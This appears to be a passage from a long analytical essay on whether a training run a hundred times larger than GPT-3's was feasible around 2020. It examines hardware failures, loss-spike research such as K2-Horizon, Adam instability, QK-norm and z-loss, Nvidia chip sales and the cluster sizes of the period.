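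This changes the estimate for the hundredfold run that Jones imagined. With 39,000 A100s and Llama 3's failure rate, it would have stopped about every 78 minutes, instead of every 20 minutes at OPT's rate. Losing 17 minutes each time would waste just over a fifth of the run, which a company could afford. BLOOM's routine of saving a checkpoint every three hours would not have worked, because only about one three-hour stretch in ten would pass without a failure. If each failure had set the run back five hours, as with OPT, the run would hardly have advanced.

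A company with fast storage could fairly easily have saved checkpoints more often, since Nvidia's Selene could write one for a trillion-parameter model in a minute or two. Finding the faulty machine among thousands takes more practice, which most work on a company's clusters does not provide. Meta's engineers studied 11 months of activity on two A100 clusters that served many kinds of research, and found that jobs on about 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of jobs but used 12% of GPU resources. In 2020 a company could have run a large, busy cluster for years without experiencing the failures that a single very large job would have every day.

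### K2-Horizon, four years later

*K2-Horizon*, which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi published in November 2026, suggests that the loss of large models has not become steadier, as it should have by now if they had become routine to train. The paper describes six models and counts loss spikes in both the finished models and the attempts that the team discarded.

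The largest model is a mixture of experts with 375 billion parameters, and it uses about 23 billion of them for each token. It trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases with different data, using H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, the training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times as much as GPT-3 and a little less than PaLM.

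The team detected spikes with a score that compares the loss at each step with its recent history:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median distance from that median)

For ordinary random noise, the denominator is about one standard deviation. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps.

Phase 1 had 267 such episodes in 210,000 steps. Of these, 184 (69%) happened on branches that the team abandoned by going back to a checkpoint, so the finished model's history contains only 83. Phase 2 had 109 episodes in 240,000 steps, 35% of them on abandoned branches. Over both phases the team made 40 rollbacks (returns to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one), 35 of them after a spike. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, just under 1% of the run.

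Rollbacks are a fairer way to compare the stability of K2-Horizon and PaLM than episodes, and K2-Horizon had 40, about twice as many as PaLM. K2-Horizon's two phases had 376 episodes in total, about 19 times PaLM's count, but half of the phase 1 episodes in the finished model's history lasted four steps or fewer, and Google's engineers might not have counted episodes that short. The total also counts a spike again each time it recurs when the model repeats the same steps.

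A program handled most of the spikes. Every 30 minutes it read the latest losses, which were normally around 0.9, and looked for ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the job from the last checkpoint before the spike. The job saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so the restart itself discarded little work. The thresholds were fixed, so the engineers would have had to change them whenever the normal loss changed. A more sensitive test only notified the engineers.

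The program could not always get the run past a spike. Late in phase 1, around step 199,555, the loss rose twentyfold to about 18, and the job went back to step 199,500. It made ten attempts from there. Six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps. The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the model passed the same point without a spike. The loss spiked again near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The job restarted from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than 40 times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the last of these spikes.

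The team deliberately left the program with no limit on such repetition. An engineer who saw repeated failures at one step knew that the checkpoint itself was bad and then chose how far to go back. If all 40 of those attempts had run until the program's next check, they would have wasted up to 20 hours.

This episode effectively repeats PaLM's replay test. If the model read the same data each time, as the team's use of the word "replay" suggests, then that data repeatedly caused a spike when training restarted from one checkpoint but not when it restarted from an earlier one. The fault therefore lay at least partly in the state of the model, which had already gone wrong when the software saved the later checkpoint, some 40 steps before the loss spiked. The gradient tended to be larger than usual only in the ten steps before a spike, and the team found no useful signal earlier than that.

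### Smaller models and older ones

The other five K2-Horizon models let readers check whether instability grows with size. The FLOP totals in the table use the usual rule and count only the parameters each token uses.

| Model | FLOP | Spike episodes | Share on discarded branches | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 2.7 × 10²² | 67 | 3% | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 226 | 0.4% | 0.1 |
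| 7 billion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 509 | 21% | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 105 | 5% | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 6.1 × 10²³ | 33 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 267 | 69% | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 109 | 35% | 4.6 |

The largest model in the table was the least stable, but the other models did not become less stable with size. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks, one of which discarded 22,124 steps, while the 32-billion-parameter model needed 13, even though it used more than four times as much computing and read the same batches in the same order. The 32-billion-parameter model also used twice as much computing as the 375-billion-parameter model and was far more stable.

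The largest model differed from most of the others in ways besides its size. Four of the five smaller models used a modified form of normalisation, the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a range, but the 375-billion-parameter model did not. *K2-Horizon* reports that this modification made training considerably more stable. However, the troublesome 7-billion-parameter model used it too, and the steady 0.9-billion-parameter model didn't. Each model was trained only once, so chance could also explain some of the differences. Meta was similarly surprised when its 66-billion-parameter model was less stable than OPT-175B.

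The timing of the spikes may have depended more on the learning rate than on model size. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the same team's previous model, which had 70 billion parameters and used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its learning rate fell gradually through the run, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. For most of the K2-Horizon models, the team kept the learning rate at its peak throughout, and between 43% and 67% of the spikes came in the first 40%. Only the 0.9-billion-parameter model had a falling learning rate, and 91% of its spikes came early. The team suspects that the constant rate made spikes continue later in training. If so, the engineers could have avoided some of the 375-billion-parameter model's spikes by lowering the learning rate during the run.

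This evidence weakens the argument against a sudden scale-up that every increase in size brings worse instability. But it also gives anyone planning a single huge run little reason to expect a smooth one. After training the 32-billion-parameter model smoothly, a team would have had no reason to expect 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps from its next model. A team that had struggled with 7 billion parameters might have given up too early.

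Teams have meanwhile made spikes easier to deal with. K2-V2 already had an automatic monitor, which ignored brief spikes and restarted the job only for long ones, because the team had seen that long spikes sometimes harmed the model's performance on tests. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with around 300 billion parameters, describes a method that doesn't require returning to an earlier point in the run. When the software detects a spike, it cancels that step's update and mixes that step's data randomly into later batches. If the spike continues, it also lowers the learning rate for the affected step. The Ling team found spikes hard to eliminate completely, but reported that these measures reduced the damage.

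Loss spikes and hardware failures still occurred in November 2026, but software did most of the work of responding to them, so each one took minutes of computing instead of hours of an engineer's time. Most of that software had not been written in 2020, which is evidence against a scale-up within months. The obstacle was temporary, because ordinary engineering was enough to produce the software.

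### Runs without records

All these conclusions come from a small and unrepresentative group of runs. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logbooks, has four entries for 2021 and 2022: BigScience's early trials, BLOOM, OPT-175B and GLM-130B. All four come from teams that released their models openly. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had the means to attempt much larger models, but the list includes no logbooks from them.

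Failed runs are especially likely to be missing from the public record, since companies have little reason to publish notes on a model they abandoned. BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials are public because the collaboration worked in the open from the beginning and its engineers could describe them as lessons for training BLOOM. The public record therefore probably makes large runs look easier than they were.

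The final loss curve of a successful run can omit most of the problems that occurred during training. The curve for K2-Horizon's largest model shows 83 spikes in phase 1 but leaves out another 184 that the team discarded. Many papers report a smooth curve without mentioning discarded branches, which is weak evidence that training went smoothly.

The records also cannot show whether anyone tried to train a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 in 2020 or 2021 and gave up. If a company had tried, its engineers would have learned more about the difficulty of such a run than anyone can learn from the records of BLOOM, PaLM and OPT-175B.

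## Experiments on sudden jumps in training loss

Google's engineers got PaLM past its loss spikes by skipping data, but they never found the cause, so their success gave little assurance about a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Engineers can predict hardware failures, but if loss spikes appear only at full size, nobody can study them cheaply, and every larger run risks wasting a large sum, such as $250m if a $500m run diverged halfway.

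In April 2023, Molybog, Albert and colleagues at Meta still described instability as "posing a threat to further scaling" in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*. They warned that a spike reproduced in a small model may have a different cause and cure from one in a large model. In 2025, *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* still described studying instability directly in full-size training as too expensive to be feasible, and used small models instead.

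### Large-model failures in small models

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found a way to study two kinds of training failure with little compute. They trained models with 2.4 million to 4.8 billion parameters at peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. (GPT-3's peak was 0.00006.) At the high rates, small models failed in ways that other teams had reported only in much larger ones. Larger models failed at lower rates, so raising the learning rate had some of the same effect as increasing the model's size.

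The first failure occurs in attention, the part of each layer that decides which earlier tokens matter for the current one. For each position i the model computes a list of d numbers called a query, q, and for each position j a list called a key, k. Their product gives a raw score, or logit:

z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The model then turns each logit z into a weight proportional to e^z, with the weights adding up to 1. If one logit exceeds the others by 10, its position gets about 22,000 times as much weight as any other. When queries and keys grow during training, the logits grow with them, until each position attends to a single token and the model can hardly learn to attend to anything else. Dehghani and colleagues had seen this happen in an image model with 22 billion parameters.

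The fix, QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. Ignoring a learned scale factor, no logit can then exceed √d, which is about 11 for d = 128. With QK-norm, Wortsman and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3.

The second failure occurs in the output layer, which computes a logit y for every token in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities:

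p_i = e^(y_i) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_j) over all tokens

Adding the same number to every logit changes Z but leaves the probabilities as they were, so the ordinary loss does nothing to keep the logits near zero. In some runs they drifted to very negative values and the loss diverged towards the end of training. PaLM's engineers had seen this drift and added a penalty called z-loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.0001 × (log Z)²

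In the small models, the failure appeared only without weight decay, and z-loss cured it.

Wortsman and colleagues correctly predicted that a model would diverge before they trained it, which is the most useful result for anyone planning a larger run. They had noticed that every run whose largest attention logit passed 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest logit at each model size and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

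That prediction extended only one step beyond the model sizes Wortsman and colleagues had already tested. Even with QK-norm, larger models remained more sensitive to the learning rate, and adding layers increased the sensitivity faster than widening them. The experiments made it possible to study two failures with little compute, but they covered slow divergence, not the sudden spikes that interrupted the training of PaLM, the largest model of the time.

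### Adam's part in sudden spikes

Molybog and colleagues, who included Zhang and Roller from the OPT project, studied sudden spikes in large models directly. They compared four training runs:

| Parameters | Layers | Examples per batch | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 2,048 | None |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | None |
| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | Moderate |
| 546 billion | 108 | 65,536 | Severe |

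Model size, depth and batch size all increase down the table, so it is hard to tell which one matters. But the models with 30 and 65 billion parameters had the same batch size and equally wide layers, and differed mainly in depth. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' finding about adding layers.

Molybog and colleagues blamed Adam, which moves each parameter by η · m / (√v + ε), with ε at 10⁻⁸ in their runs. If a gradient stays at a steady value g, the averages m and √v settle at g and |g|, and the move is

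η × g / (|g| + ε)

The update is 99% of the learning rate η when g is 10⁻⁶, but only 1% when g is 10⁻¹⁰. In the largest model, gradients in some early layers shrank below ε during training, so those layers almost stopped changing. Because the batch was large and the parameters hardly changed, each gradient closely resembled the one before.

The rest of the model kept learning, and eventually a batch required the early layers to change. Their gradients rose above ε, and nearly all their parameters moved by almost the full learning rate at once. Updates that large and uniform no longer follow the slope of the loss, so the loss rose, the gradients grew and the next updates were worse. Once the gradients began to vary again from step to step, the updates returned to normal and the loss usually fell. Molybog and colleagues found the expected pattern of updates in some layers of the models whose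 loss spiked and in no layers of the two whose loss didn't.

Most spikes in the 546-billion-parameter run ended within about a dozen steps without intervention, but they became more frequent late in training, and after at least one of them the loss stayed high. According to the theory, skipping data helps because it removes the batch that sets off the chain reaction, but the early layers remain just as vulnerable to the next unusual batch. Every other remedy that Molybog and colleagues considered also had drawbacks, and they concluded that there was "no silver bullet". A lower learning rate or a smaller batch slows training, and a smaller ε is hard to combine with 16-bit numbers.

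In June 2025 a group in Shanghai proposed a related mechanism. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, started with about the simplest problem possible, minimising ½θ² for a single parameter θ. The gradient is θ itself, so without the averaging in m, and ignoring ε, Adam's update is

θ ← (1 − η/√v) × θ

As θ approaches zero, the gradients and v shrink, so η/√v rises. Once η/√v passes 2, the factor in brackets is below −1, and each step overshoots zero and lands further away than it started. (With Adam's usual averaging of the gradient, the threshold is 38.) The growing gradients eventually raise v and shorten the steps, but this can take many steps because v is an average over past gradients. When Adam's constant β₂ is close to 1, old gradients fade slowly from that average, and the earlier, small ones dominate it. In one run with β₂ = 0.99,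 the steps became unstable at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845, and the loss spiked. In another run, with β₂ = 0.5 and a shorter average for m as well, v rose at once and the loss only wobbled.

Bai and colleagues then looked for the same sequence in language models. A model with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes. At each one, a measure of instability based on this theory stayed above its threshold for three steps in a row. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 reduced the spikes. A model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, also had fewer spikes as they lowered β₂.

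Two other projects support this account. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that lowering β₂ and moving the normalisation step to the start of each layer stopped the spikes in its chemistry models, while more weight decay only delayed them. *COPUS* reports spikes just after increases in batch size, when the software had raised the learning rate but v still reflected the earlier gradients.

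A lower β₂ was already a known remedy, though. GPT-3 had used 0.95 in 2020. OPT-175B and the largest model in Molybog and colleagues' study used the same value, and their training loss still spiked. Bai and colleagues' explanation may be right about models trained at 0.999, but on its own it was little help to a company that already followed OpenAI's published settings.

### A line of code that had gone missing

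Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, looked for the cause in the model's starting values instead of the optimizer. Each part of a layer adds its output to the numbers it received, so the original numbers also pass straight through, along a route called the shortcut. In the backward pass, the part that holds most of a layer's parameters can multiply the gradient by at most about

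1 + C × σ₁σ₂ / σ_x

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the parameters in its two matrices, σ_x is the typical size of the numbers on the shortcut, and C grows with the width of the layer. If the fraction is large, gradients can explode as they pass back through dozens of layers. Training should therefore be stable if the parameters start small and the numbers on the shortcut do not.

Common software met the first condition but not the second. It started the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) at a typical size of √(2/(5d)), where d is the width of the model. This size is about 0.005 in a model as wide as BLOOM and shrinks as models get wider, so the risk of a sudden jump in loss grows with width. Multiplying the embeddings by √d brings their typical size to 0.63 at any width. The original transformer of 2017 did this, but later software left it out.

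Takase and colleagues tested four versions of a model at 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The standard version spiked, more often at the larger size. The version with GLM-130B's remedy, which shrinks the gradient of the embeddings, also spiked. The version that multiplied the embeddings by √d and the one that normalised them, as BLOOM did, had no spikes. The GLM team's remedy had been enough to finish their model, but it did not address the cause of the spikes.

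Takase and colleagues also compared the standard and √d versions at 13 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began rising after about 10,000 steps and training failed, while the √d model trained smoothly. At 0.0001, both trained successfully and performed about equally well. A team that knew nothing about embeddings could therefore have avoided the failure by lowering the learning rate, as Meta did repeatedly with OPT-175B, but its model would have been slightly worse than the √d model trained at the higher rate. Takase and colleagues did not claim a complete solution, and advised combining their method with others such as z-loss.

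### Rounding errors late in training

Output logits can destabilize training through an effect that does not appear in exact arithmetic. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, published in October 2026, covers models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It focuses on what it calls time-bomb spikes, which are divergences that occur after a long period of apparently healthy training and from which the run never recovers.

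Suppose that two tokens have logits of 0 and 1, which makes the second about 2.7 times as likely as the first. Adding 1,000 to both logits should leave this ratio unchanged. But bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024, so both logits round to 1,000 and the tokens become equally likely.

Adam makes the average output logit drift. The gradients of the output logits sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves their average unchanged. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its own √v, which depends heavily on how common the token is, so the updates no longer cancel out.

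To test whether rounding caused the failures, the researchers trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.1, varying only the precision of the output layer. The runs failed earliest when the whole layer used bfloat16. They failed later when the software stored the layer's parameters as 32-bit numbers (FP32) but still multiplied in bfloat16. All five runs stayed stable to the end when the layer used FP32 throughout. The logits grew in every case, but the loss diverged only where rounding errors grew with them.

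Three remedies that need less compute also worked in these tests: z-loss, subtracting the average output embedding after each step, and replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer in the output layer alone. All three kept the rounding errors small, although people had designed them for different reasons.

The same study also examined loss spikes from which training recovered. Skipping batches only postponed them. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. Adding learned scale factors to the normalisation steps greatly reduced the spikes in five matched pairs of runs.

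Time-bomb spikes probably mattered little to a 2020-style training run. The 28-million-parameter models were trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Runs on V100s also used FP16, which is more precise than bfloat16 and can represent multiples of 0.5 between 512 and 1,024. But FP16 made gradients overflow in OPT-175B, and BigScience credited bfloat16 with making BLOOM stable. Switching to bfloat16 therefore removed the overflow problem but made time-bomb spikes more likely.

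### Agreement and conflict

Most of these experiments suggest that the main problem is the state of the model and its optimizer, with the data as a trigger. *Every FLOP Counts* likewise attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. Bad data alone can cause a spike early in a run. JetBrains engineers traced two spikes at the very start of training to passages with hardly any variety, such as one token repeated throughout, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). The chemistry team, however, could not link their spikes to any particular data, and the spikes came back after they reshuffled the data.

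The advice on ε conflicts. Molybog and colleagues suggested making it smaller. Wortsman and colleagues found support for this in a model with 4.8 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. But Bai and colleagues stopped a loss spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 just as the spike began. These findings may be compatible, since a large ε shortens every step, which halts an overshoot but also stops layers with small gradients from learning.

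Studies also disagree about batch size. Molybog and colleagues expected smaller batches to reduce spikes, but the chemistry models spiked earlier with smaller batches, and preliminary tests in the quantization study gave the same result for time-bomb spikes. An engineer who had read all of this work would still have to test two basic settings on their own model to know which way to change them.

Researchers had not settled what causes loss spikes by late 2026. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) calls spikes a "mysterious phenomenon both theoretically and empirically" and shows that even simple linear models can have them. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a review of about 200 papers, lists the cause of spikes in large training runs as an open problem. There may be several causes, in which case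 a team could fix one and then run into another.

### From 400 million parameters to 400 billion

A remedy that works in a model with 400 million parameters may not work in one with 400 billion, which is a thousand times larger. The only conclusive test would be to train the large model twice, with and without the remedy, and hardly anyone can afford that. The largest such comparison in these studies is by Takase and colleagues, at 13 billion parameters. Evidence from larger models comes from single runs in which engineers changed many things at once.

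Trinity Large's published dimensions imply roughly 400 billion parameters. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the engineers multiplied the embeddings by √d, following Takase and colleagues. Early runs failed anyway, because the model, a mixture of experts, came to rely on too few of its experts. The models that Takase and colleagues tested had no experts, so their experiments could not have revealed this problem. The engineers also meant to use z-loss, but a bug set its weight to zero, so the run did not test whether z-loss works at that size.

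Another of their remedies did carry over from small experiments to a large run. Long documents were making some parts of a batch much harder than others, so the engineers mixed documents more thoroughly. This reduced the unevenness by 46% in small experiments. When they introduced it partway through training Trinity Large, the unevenness fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, though they changed the mix of data at the same time.

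Results from other recent runs are mixed. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one loss spike during the entire training of a large mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters per token. Its engineers monitored the optimizer and the experts closely and fixed recurring faults as they found them. The *K2-V2* team found in small models that a badly chosen optimizer setting made spikes more frequent. They tuned that setting before training their 70-billion-parameter model, but its loss still spiked.

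In the same team's next project, four of the *K2-Horizon* models, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, followed nearly identical loss curves once the team adjusted for scale. The team could therefore use a small run to predict the general course of a larger one very well, but not its interruptions, since the 7-billion-parameter model needed far more rollbacks than the other three and spikes continued in the 375-billion-parameter model.

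### What a company could have known in 2020

The small-scale experiments would have been affordable in 2020. Wortsman and colleagues' standard run had 100,000 steps of 131,072 tokens, so even their largest model would have taken

6 × 4.8 billion × 13.1 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/800 of GPT-3's total, or roughly $6,000 at the price Jones assumed. A hundred such runs would have cost $600,000, or 0.06% of the budget of a $1bn project. Companies could have afforded this, but they did not know that a high learning rate would bring out these failures in a small model.

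Some of the remedies had also been published already. Multiplying the embeddings by √d dated from 2017, the lower β₂ was in GPT-3's published settings, and Henry and colleagues proposed normalising queries and keys in 2020. But engineers had no experiment showing which of the many published tricks would matter at a larger size, and BigScience spent months in 2021 on a model that kept diverging. Z-loss appeared with PaLM in April 2022, and all the studies of mechanisms came out in 2023 or later, after Jones's 18 months had ended.

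Cheap experiments and a few lines of code removed some of the instability, which suggests that it was never a lasting barrier to using the hardware. But research published in 2023 cannot show that the problem was easy to solve in 2020, because researchers may have needed the failures of OPT-175B, PaLM and BigScience's trials to know what to look for. A careful company with $1bn could have reduced the risk by first training a model a tenth of the final size, for about $50m. That would have used up months of Jones's 18 and, if the company had released the model, warned everyone else in a way that a sudden jump in scale would not.

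## Figures on chip supply and cluster size

A company would still have needed enough chips for the full run, however many small experiments it ran. Jones thought one company could buy them, and worried only that several companies buying at once would exhaust the supply. Nvidia's sales and the clusters of the time can be used to test both ideas.

### Chips for the hundredfold run

For a run that finishes in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds,

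chips = 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP / (useful speed per chip × 7.8 million seconds)

The answer depends heavily on the speed.

| Chip and assumed speed | Useful FLOP per second | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A100, OPT-175B's top speed taken at face value | 147 trillion | 27,000 |
| A100, the same speed without repeated forward passes | 110 trillion | 37,000 |
| A100, OPT-175B's average including stoppages | 66 trillion | 61,000 |
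| V100, speed measured on GPT-3 | 24.6 trillion | 164,000 |
| V100, theoretical peak | 130 trillion | 31,000 |

The lowest A100 figure is too low because OPT's 147 trillion operations per second include repeated forward passes. Excluding them raises the figure to 37,000 chips, close to the 39,000 implied by Nvidia's own speed tests.

OpenAI measured this V100 speed for Patterson and colleagues. It is only 20% of the chip's peak, so assuming the full peak, as *Carbontracker* did, would understate the number of V100s needed more than fivefold. Microsoft's machine for OpenAI, with 10,000 V100s, had about 6% of the chips the run needed.

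Jones based his estimate on V100s, although Nvidia had launched the A100 in May 2020, two months before his post. The A100 reduced the number of chips needed for the run by more than three quarters, so in this respect he made the run look harder than it was. According to CRN's *Nvidia Data Center Sales Soar As Hyperscalers Adopt A100 GPU*, the chip brought in "meaningful" revenue in its first quarter, with strong demand from the largest cloud companies.

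### Nvidia's sales

Jones put GPT-3's $5m worth of V100 chips at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. *NVIDIA Reports Q1 FY2021 Earnings*, by the journalist Smith (2020), gives those sales as $1.141bn for the quarter to April 2020. The true share was therefore about 0.4%.

He based his figure on 500 chips running for a year, but Patterson and colleagues give 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days. Buying 10,000 chips at his price of $10,000 each would have cost $100m, or 9% of the quarter's sales.

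The difference matters more for the hundredfold run. By Jones's numbers, a run spread over a year would have needed 50,000 V100s for $500m, or 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales that quarter. To finish in 90 days at the speed OpenAI measured, a company would have needed $1.6bn of V100s, more than all of those sales. At $12,000 each, the price that the research group Epoch AI uses, 39,000 A100s would have cost $468m.

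The next table compares that sum with Nvidia's data-centre revenue in each quarter. It draws on Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, other Nvidia results, including Nvidia (2021) and Nvidia (2023), and two reports by the market research firm Futurum Group, *NVIDIA Q2 Revenue Up 3% YoY as Gaming Slows Post-Pandemic* and *NVIDIA Revenue Beats Estimates, Fueled by Data Center Growth*. The figures for the quarters to October 2020 and April 2022 are each the annual total minus the other three quarters.

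| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Share that 39,000 A100s would take |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2020 | $1.14bn | 41% |
| May–July 2020 | $1.75bn | 27% |
| August–October 2020 | $1.90bn | 25% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | $1.90bn | 25% |
| February–April 2021 | $2.05bn | 23% |
| May–July 2021 | $2.37bn | 20% |
| August–October 2021 | $2.94bn | 16% |
| November 2021–January 2022 | $3.26bn | 14% |
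| February–April 2022 | $3.75bn | 12% |
| May–July 2022 | $3.81bn | 12% |
| August–October 2022 | $3.83bn | 12% |
| November 2022–January 2023 | $3.62bn | 13% |

These shares are too low, because not all of the revenue came from chips. Part of the jump in mid-2020 came from Mellanox, a network equipment maker that Nvidia had just bought and whose sales it began to include that quarter. CRN's *Nvidia CEO* reports that sales of data-centre computing products in the quarter to January 2021 were 45% higher than the $968m of a year earlier. That makes them about $1.4bn and leaves roughly $500m for networking. The order would have made up a third of the $1.4bn, which also included older chips and complete servers.

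Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue, prices and the company's comments to investors. Its estimates begin in 2022 and total about 700,000 A100s from February to December. The highest quarterly estimate is 226,000, for April to June, with a plausible range of 173,000 to 294,000. The hundredfold run would have needed about 6% of the 700,000. The world therefore had plenty of A100s for such a run by 2022, but Jones's 18 months were ending or already over. In 2020 Nvidia's data-centre business was roughly half its 2022 size and still sold many older chips.

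### Chips sold and chips in one cluster

Sales figures cover chips in thousands of separate machine rooms, with no single fast network connecting them. According to CRN, more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2021 came from supercomputing centres, financial companies, universities, consumer internet companies and similar customers.

Clusters at the time were much smaller than the one needed for the hundredfold run. In May 2020 Microsoft announced its machine for OpenAI, which had 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit network connection for each server. Google's TPU v4 pods, announced a year later, each connected 4,096 chips. In January 2022 Meta announced its Research SuperCluster, which had 6,080 A100s, and planned to expand it to 16,000 during the year. According to BigScience, France's Jean Zay supercomputer had 416 A100s to train BLOOM.

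The times below assume no breakdowns and 24.6 trillion useful operations per second for a V100, 110 trillion for an A100 and 120 trillion for a TPU v4. The TPU figure is roughly what PaLM's utilisation implies.

| Cluster | Accelerators | Time for the hundredfold run |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's machine for OpenAI, May 2020 | 10,000 V100s | 4 years |
| Nvidia's Selene, April 2021 | 4,480 A100s | 2 years |
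| One Google TPU v4 pod, 2021 | 4,096 TPU v4s | 2 years |
| Meta's Research SuperCluster, January 2022 | 6,080 A100s | 18 months |
| The same cluster, as planned for late 2022 | 16,000 A100s | 7 months |
| Jean Zay, March 2022 | 416 A100s | 22 years |

None of the machines running by January 2022 could have finished the job within a year. This is better evidence against a scale-up within months than the sales figures are, since a company would have had to build a new cluster several times larger than any of these. It is weak evidence of how large a cluster the companies could have built, because they had sized their clusters for the models they wanted to train. Even Meta's planned 16,000 chips were only about 2% of the A100s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia shipped in 2022.

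Google came closest to the required size. In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote that the company was deploying numerous TPU v4s, many of them going to Oklahoma. In May 2022 Google announced that its data centre there had eight pods, or 32,768 chips. At PaLM's speed per chip, they could have completed about 97% of the hundredfold run in 90 days. The announcement came 22 months after Jones's post, and Google was offering the machines to cloud customers, so its researchers may not have been free to use them all. The pods were also separate networks, and nobody had published a training run across eight, though PaLM had trained across two.

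### The semiconductor shortage

Many industries, including car and game console manufacturing, ran short of semiconductors from late 2020. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said early in 2021 that the company as a whole was "supply constrained". But according to CRN, he said that gaming chips were the worst affected and that data-centre customers who planned ahead with Nvidia should have no supply problem. Huang had a commercial reason to reassure buyers, but his distinction is plausible. Samsung made most of Nvidia's new gaming chips and TSMC made the A100, so a shortage of one need not have caused a shortage of the other.

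Nvidia's data-centre sales grew throughout the shortage. Revenue reached a record in the quarter to April 2021, and revenue for the year to January 2022 was 58% higher than the year before. Supply cannot have collapsed if sales grew that much, but customers may have wanted far more chips than they got.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are a better sign of strain. They rose from $2.54bn to $9.00bn in the year to January 2022, which Nvidia attributed to longer lead times throughout the supply chain. A manufacturer that must order parts further ahead finds it harder to fill a large unexpected order. The figure also covers gaming and other products, so it does not measure how long buyers of A100s had to wait.

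EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, was more directly affected by the scarcity of chips. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that the group had started with free TPUs from Google but concluded that training a model of GPT-3's size on them would take at least two years. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that had moved into cloud computing, then offered its hardware in exchange for a model its customers could use. The group hoped to release such a model as soon as August 2021.

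In February 2022, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. EleutherAI had trained it on an A100 cluster at CoreWeave, according to CoreWeave (2022). Waiting for GPUs may explain part of the delay and the smaller size, but EleutherAI also relied on volunteers and had to write much of its own software. The case is good evidence that a group without money could not get enough chips, but poor evidence about Microsoft or Google, which could have placed large orders and paid in advance.

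### Network parts and data-centre space

A company with enough GPUs could still have had trouble getting the parts to connect them. In a network like Selene's, 39,000 A100s would have needed one network card each and about 7,400 switches in total, probably more, since larger networks need extra layers of switches. Assuming $1,000 a card and $20,000 a switch, these parts would have cost about $190m, more than a third of Nvidia's quarterly networking sales at the time. Buying them would have strained the supply of network parts about as much as buying the GPUs would have strained the supply of chips.

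There is little sign that network parts were the scarcer of the two in the first winter of the shortage. Mellanox's sales fell in the quarter to January 2021, but Nvidia's chief financial officer attributed the fall to an unusually large sale to a Chinese manufacturer in the previous quarter, not to missing components. She expected growth to resume in the next quarter.

Space and electricity would have been a smaller problem for the largest companies. Training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, according to Patterson and colleagues. A 90-day run using a hundred times as much would average 60 megawatts and use about 1% of the electricity Google used in 2019. A100s would have needed less. At 400 watts each, 39,000 of them draw 16 megawatts, or perhaps 31 with servers, switches and cooling. The difficulty would have been finding that much spare power and cooling at one site, or at a few sites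 with fast links between them.

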